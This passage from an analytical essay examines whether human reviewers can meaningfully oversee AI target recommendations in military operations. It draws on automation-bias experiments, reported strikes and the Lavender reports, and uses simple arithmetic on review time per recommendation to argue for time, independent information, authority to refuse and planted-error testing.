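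Requiring both the machine's data and a person's separate assessment to indicate a threat before firing might have prevented all three shoot-downs. The Vincennes crew could have held fire because of the machine's data, and people in Kuwait with a fuller picture of the airspace could have overruled the machine. But either check could also block a shot that the ship or base needed to survive, so the rule suits the radar munition better than missile defence.

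### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999, using a simulated flying task. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, participants who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who had the same instruments but no aid.

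In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey ranked the automation in each by how much of the work it did, from gathering information to carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

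For the radar munition, the change comes when it goes from labelling every large vehicle in the square to recommending one of them for attack. This can happen without any change in the operator's formal authority. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders distinguish AI that supports the sequence of an attack from AI that controls it. By their standard, software that recommends a target only supports the attack, but this is the stage where Onnasch and colleagues found the most harm.

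The finding may not carry over from laboratories to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with nuclear-plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test. Their objections included the type of automation, the lack of a measure of routine performance and possibly low statistical power. They also noted that the operators' own ratings partly supported the original pattern. It is therefore reasonable to expect the problem in a targeting cell, but the size of the effect is unknown.

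Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators trusting AI more than if they had taken no course, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Describing an adviser as highly competent or well tested also affected how people responded.

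In a 2024 study, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tried to make the stakes of a simulated drone mission feel real by first showing participants pictures of the harm such strikes do to civilians. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, judged whether one showed an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases, and overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Deferring to a second opinion was not foolish in itself, since the images were meant to be hard to remember, but participants had no good reason to trust the robot's.

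Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public, who lack a soldier's training and don't answer to a commander. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that tests of the AI models themselves also reveal little about how people use AI under time pressure in a military hierarchy. It adds that language models trained to keep users engaged may encourage deference. For a targeting cell, the most useful experiment would give serving operators a mix of right and wrong AI recommendations, vary the time allowed, and compare their decisions with those of a group that received no AI advice.

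### Targeting speed and the Minab school

Decisions have also become much faster outside the laboratory. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in that war, as saying AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper also promised that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI tools had four times as many users as before and handled eight times as much data each day. If both figures cover the same tools and period, the data handled per user roughly doubled.

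On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they were worried about the shrinking time to intervene as well as weapons that choose their own targets. They were probably speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which listed speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Lenta.ru's Russian summary of the news report, the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

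The concern also applies to AI that supports targeting decisions but does not fire weapons. SIPRI (2025) found that such AI affects the human role, as autonomous weapons do.

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has made the issue more urgent. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outside expert's interpretation, and it is unclear what part AI played in the strike, if any. If the cause was a missed database note of the kind The Decoder described, the error could have misled a human planner just as easily.

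Poor records make such questions hard to settle, because nobody can compare strikes planned with and without AI if the records don't separate them. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the AI was introduced, though this doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the finding counts against assuming that AI advice combined with human approval must be safer than what came before.

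### A firefight in which every source was wrong

Human sources can all be wrong together even when no AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to shoot, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

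Ramos still argues that a person must make the lethal decision in ground combat, because fighting in a war-torn street requires judging intent and machines only calculate probabilities. A figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. Autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean or high altitude. Ramos also thinks that AI might have changed the outcome in 2009 by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions, so the objection is to letting AI make the lethal decision.

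The story is better evidence for having a second source of information than for relying on human judgement. Ramos had communications, air support and elite troops, and still got it wrong. The three reports may also not have been independent, because snipers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to take any movement for the enemy. A machine given the same intercepts might have made the same mistake. Ramos's acceptance of responsibility supports keeping a person in charge, though on grounds of accountability rather than accuracy.

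### Enough time to look

Supervision is real when the person has enough time, independent information, the authority to refuse and regular practice.

For n reviewers who each work for a time T and receive R recommendations between them, the average review time is

t = nT / R

Four people working an eight-hour shift have 1,920 minutes between them, if they do nothing else.

| Recommendations per shift | Average time for each |
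|---|---|
| 20 | 96 minutes |
| 200 | 9.6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 58 seconds |
| 10,000 | 11.5 seconds |

All four rows count as Level 2. In 2024 the Israeli publication +972 Magazine reported that some intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza marked as a target by software called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft later called this kind of approval "rubber-stamping". The officers were anonymous, and the Israeli military disputed the account, saying its analysts examined targets independently.

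The rule for recommendations that nobody has time to check matters even more. Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and 5% of recommendations are wrong. The four reviewers can check 128 per shift. If they receive 2,000 and approve the rest unchecked, they will approve about 95 wrong attacks. If unchecked recommendations expire instead, they will approve about one. However, nearly 1,800 correct recommendations will also expire, which a commander under pressure may find hard to accept.

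### Independent information

Suppose again that 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks a separate source and catches 80% of the errors leaves one wrong attack, while a reviewer who relies on the software's label and catches 10% leaves 4.5. For the radar munition, a separate source might be a receiver that detects the radar's transmissions, or a recent photograph that the operator examines before seeing the software's answer.

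A bipartisan bill in Congress would make this a rule. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to check targets proposed by AI against a source that doesn't use AI. The requirement would last five years and exempt missile defence. But a source that doesn't use AI isn't necessarily independent, since an old paper map and a new targeting program may both have come from the same outdated database. The bill's broader requirement is also weaker than it sounds. It calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would be enough and Level 3 would qualify.

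*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that software can narrow a reviewer's choices by ranking and filtering the options. If the munition shows its operator three trucks out of a hundred vehicles, the operator can reject all three but won't know that one of the other vehicles was the radar. Reviewers therefore need to see a sample of what the software left out.

### Authority to refuse, and practice

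An operator who has to explain every refusal but no approvals will learn to approve. The rules can correct this by treating silence as a refusal and protecting anyone who stops an attack in good faith. The operator also needs to be senior enough to refuse under pressure. If a colonel has asked why the radar is still transmitting, a sergeant watching the video may be able to refuse but be very unlikely to do so.

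Commanders can find out whether reviewers are checking the software's output by recording how often they refuse, how long they take and what they look at. A low refusal rate isn't enough evidence by itself, because it could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking.

Reliable machines also give people little practice at noticing errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So as a recogniser improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder for a person to catch.

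Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into their displays. A targeting cell could test its reviewers with planted mistakes, as long as a separate control made it impossible to act on them. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the commander could roughly estimate that they catch 80% of similar real ones. Reviewers who caught only five would need more time, better information or retraining before anyone relied on their approval.

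### Repair or removal

Some supporters of more autonomy conclude from this that the person is a formality and that armed forces should admit it. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues more carefully that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons clearly (Heller, 2023). The Vincennes incident supports that point.

In a reply to Heller, Bo disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will target far more accurately than people, and thinks it is a mistake to compare human with machine. The accidents also support Bo, because the crews and machines were working together. A fair test would compare the machine alone with the machine plus a reviewer who has the time and information to disagree with it. If adding that reviewer doesn't improve the results, there is a reason to remove the reviewer. Evidence that people miss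 errors when they have ten seconds and a label is mostly a reason to give them more time and information.

Annett and Giordano argue that the danger grows when people become less actively involved, not simply when autonomy increases. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and propose mandatory human checkpoints, outputs that people can question, and decision logs that investigators can audit. They would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short, so they are not arguing for a universal Level 2 cap. They have not tested the proposal. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, similarly urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, without fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

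Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces rapidly bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including choosing targets and judging how much civilian harm an attack may cause. Keeping AI out of those decisions would remove the temptation to approve whatever the software recommends, but it would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who ignored good data.

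Repair isn't always possible, because nobody can spend fifteen minutes checking a missile that will arrive in 33 seconds, or make a fresh check on an attack that the machine completes before anyone can react. In those cases people have to act earlier, by narrowing the classification rules and deciding when to turn on automatic fire. A person who has ten seconds to approve each shot, and who takes the blame if it goes wrong, adds very little protection.

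An operator has more time to correct a mistake with the radar munition, which can circle for up to forty minutes. While the link holds, the operator can study the truck, check for a radar signal and look along the road. An operator watching forty munitions at once, however, has an average of one minute for each.
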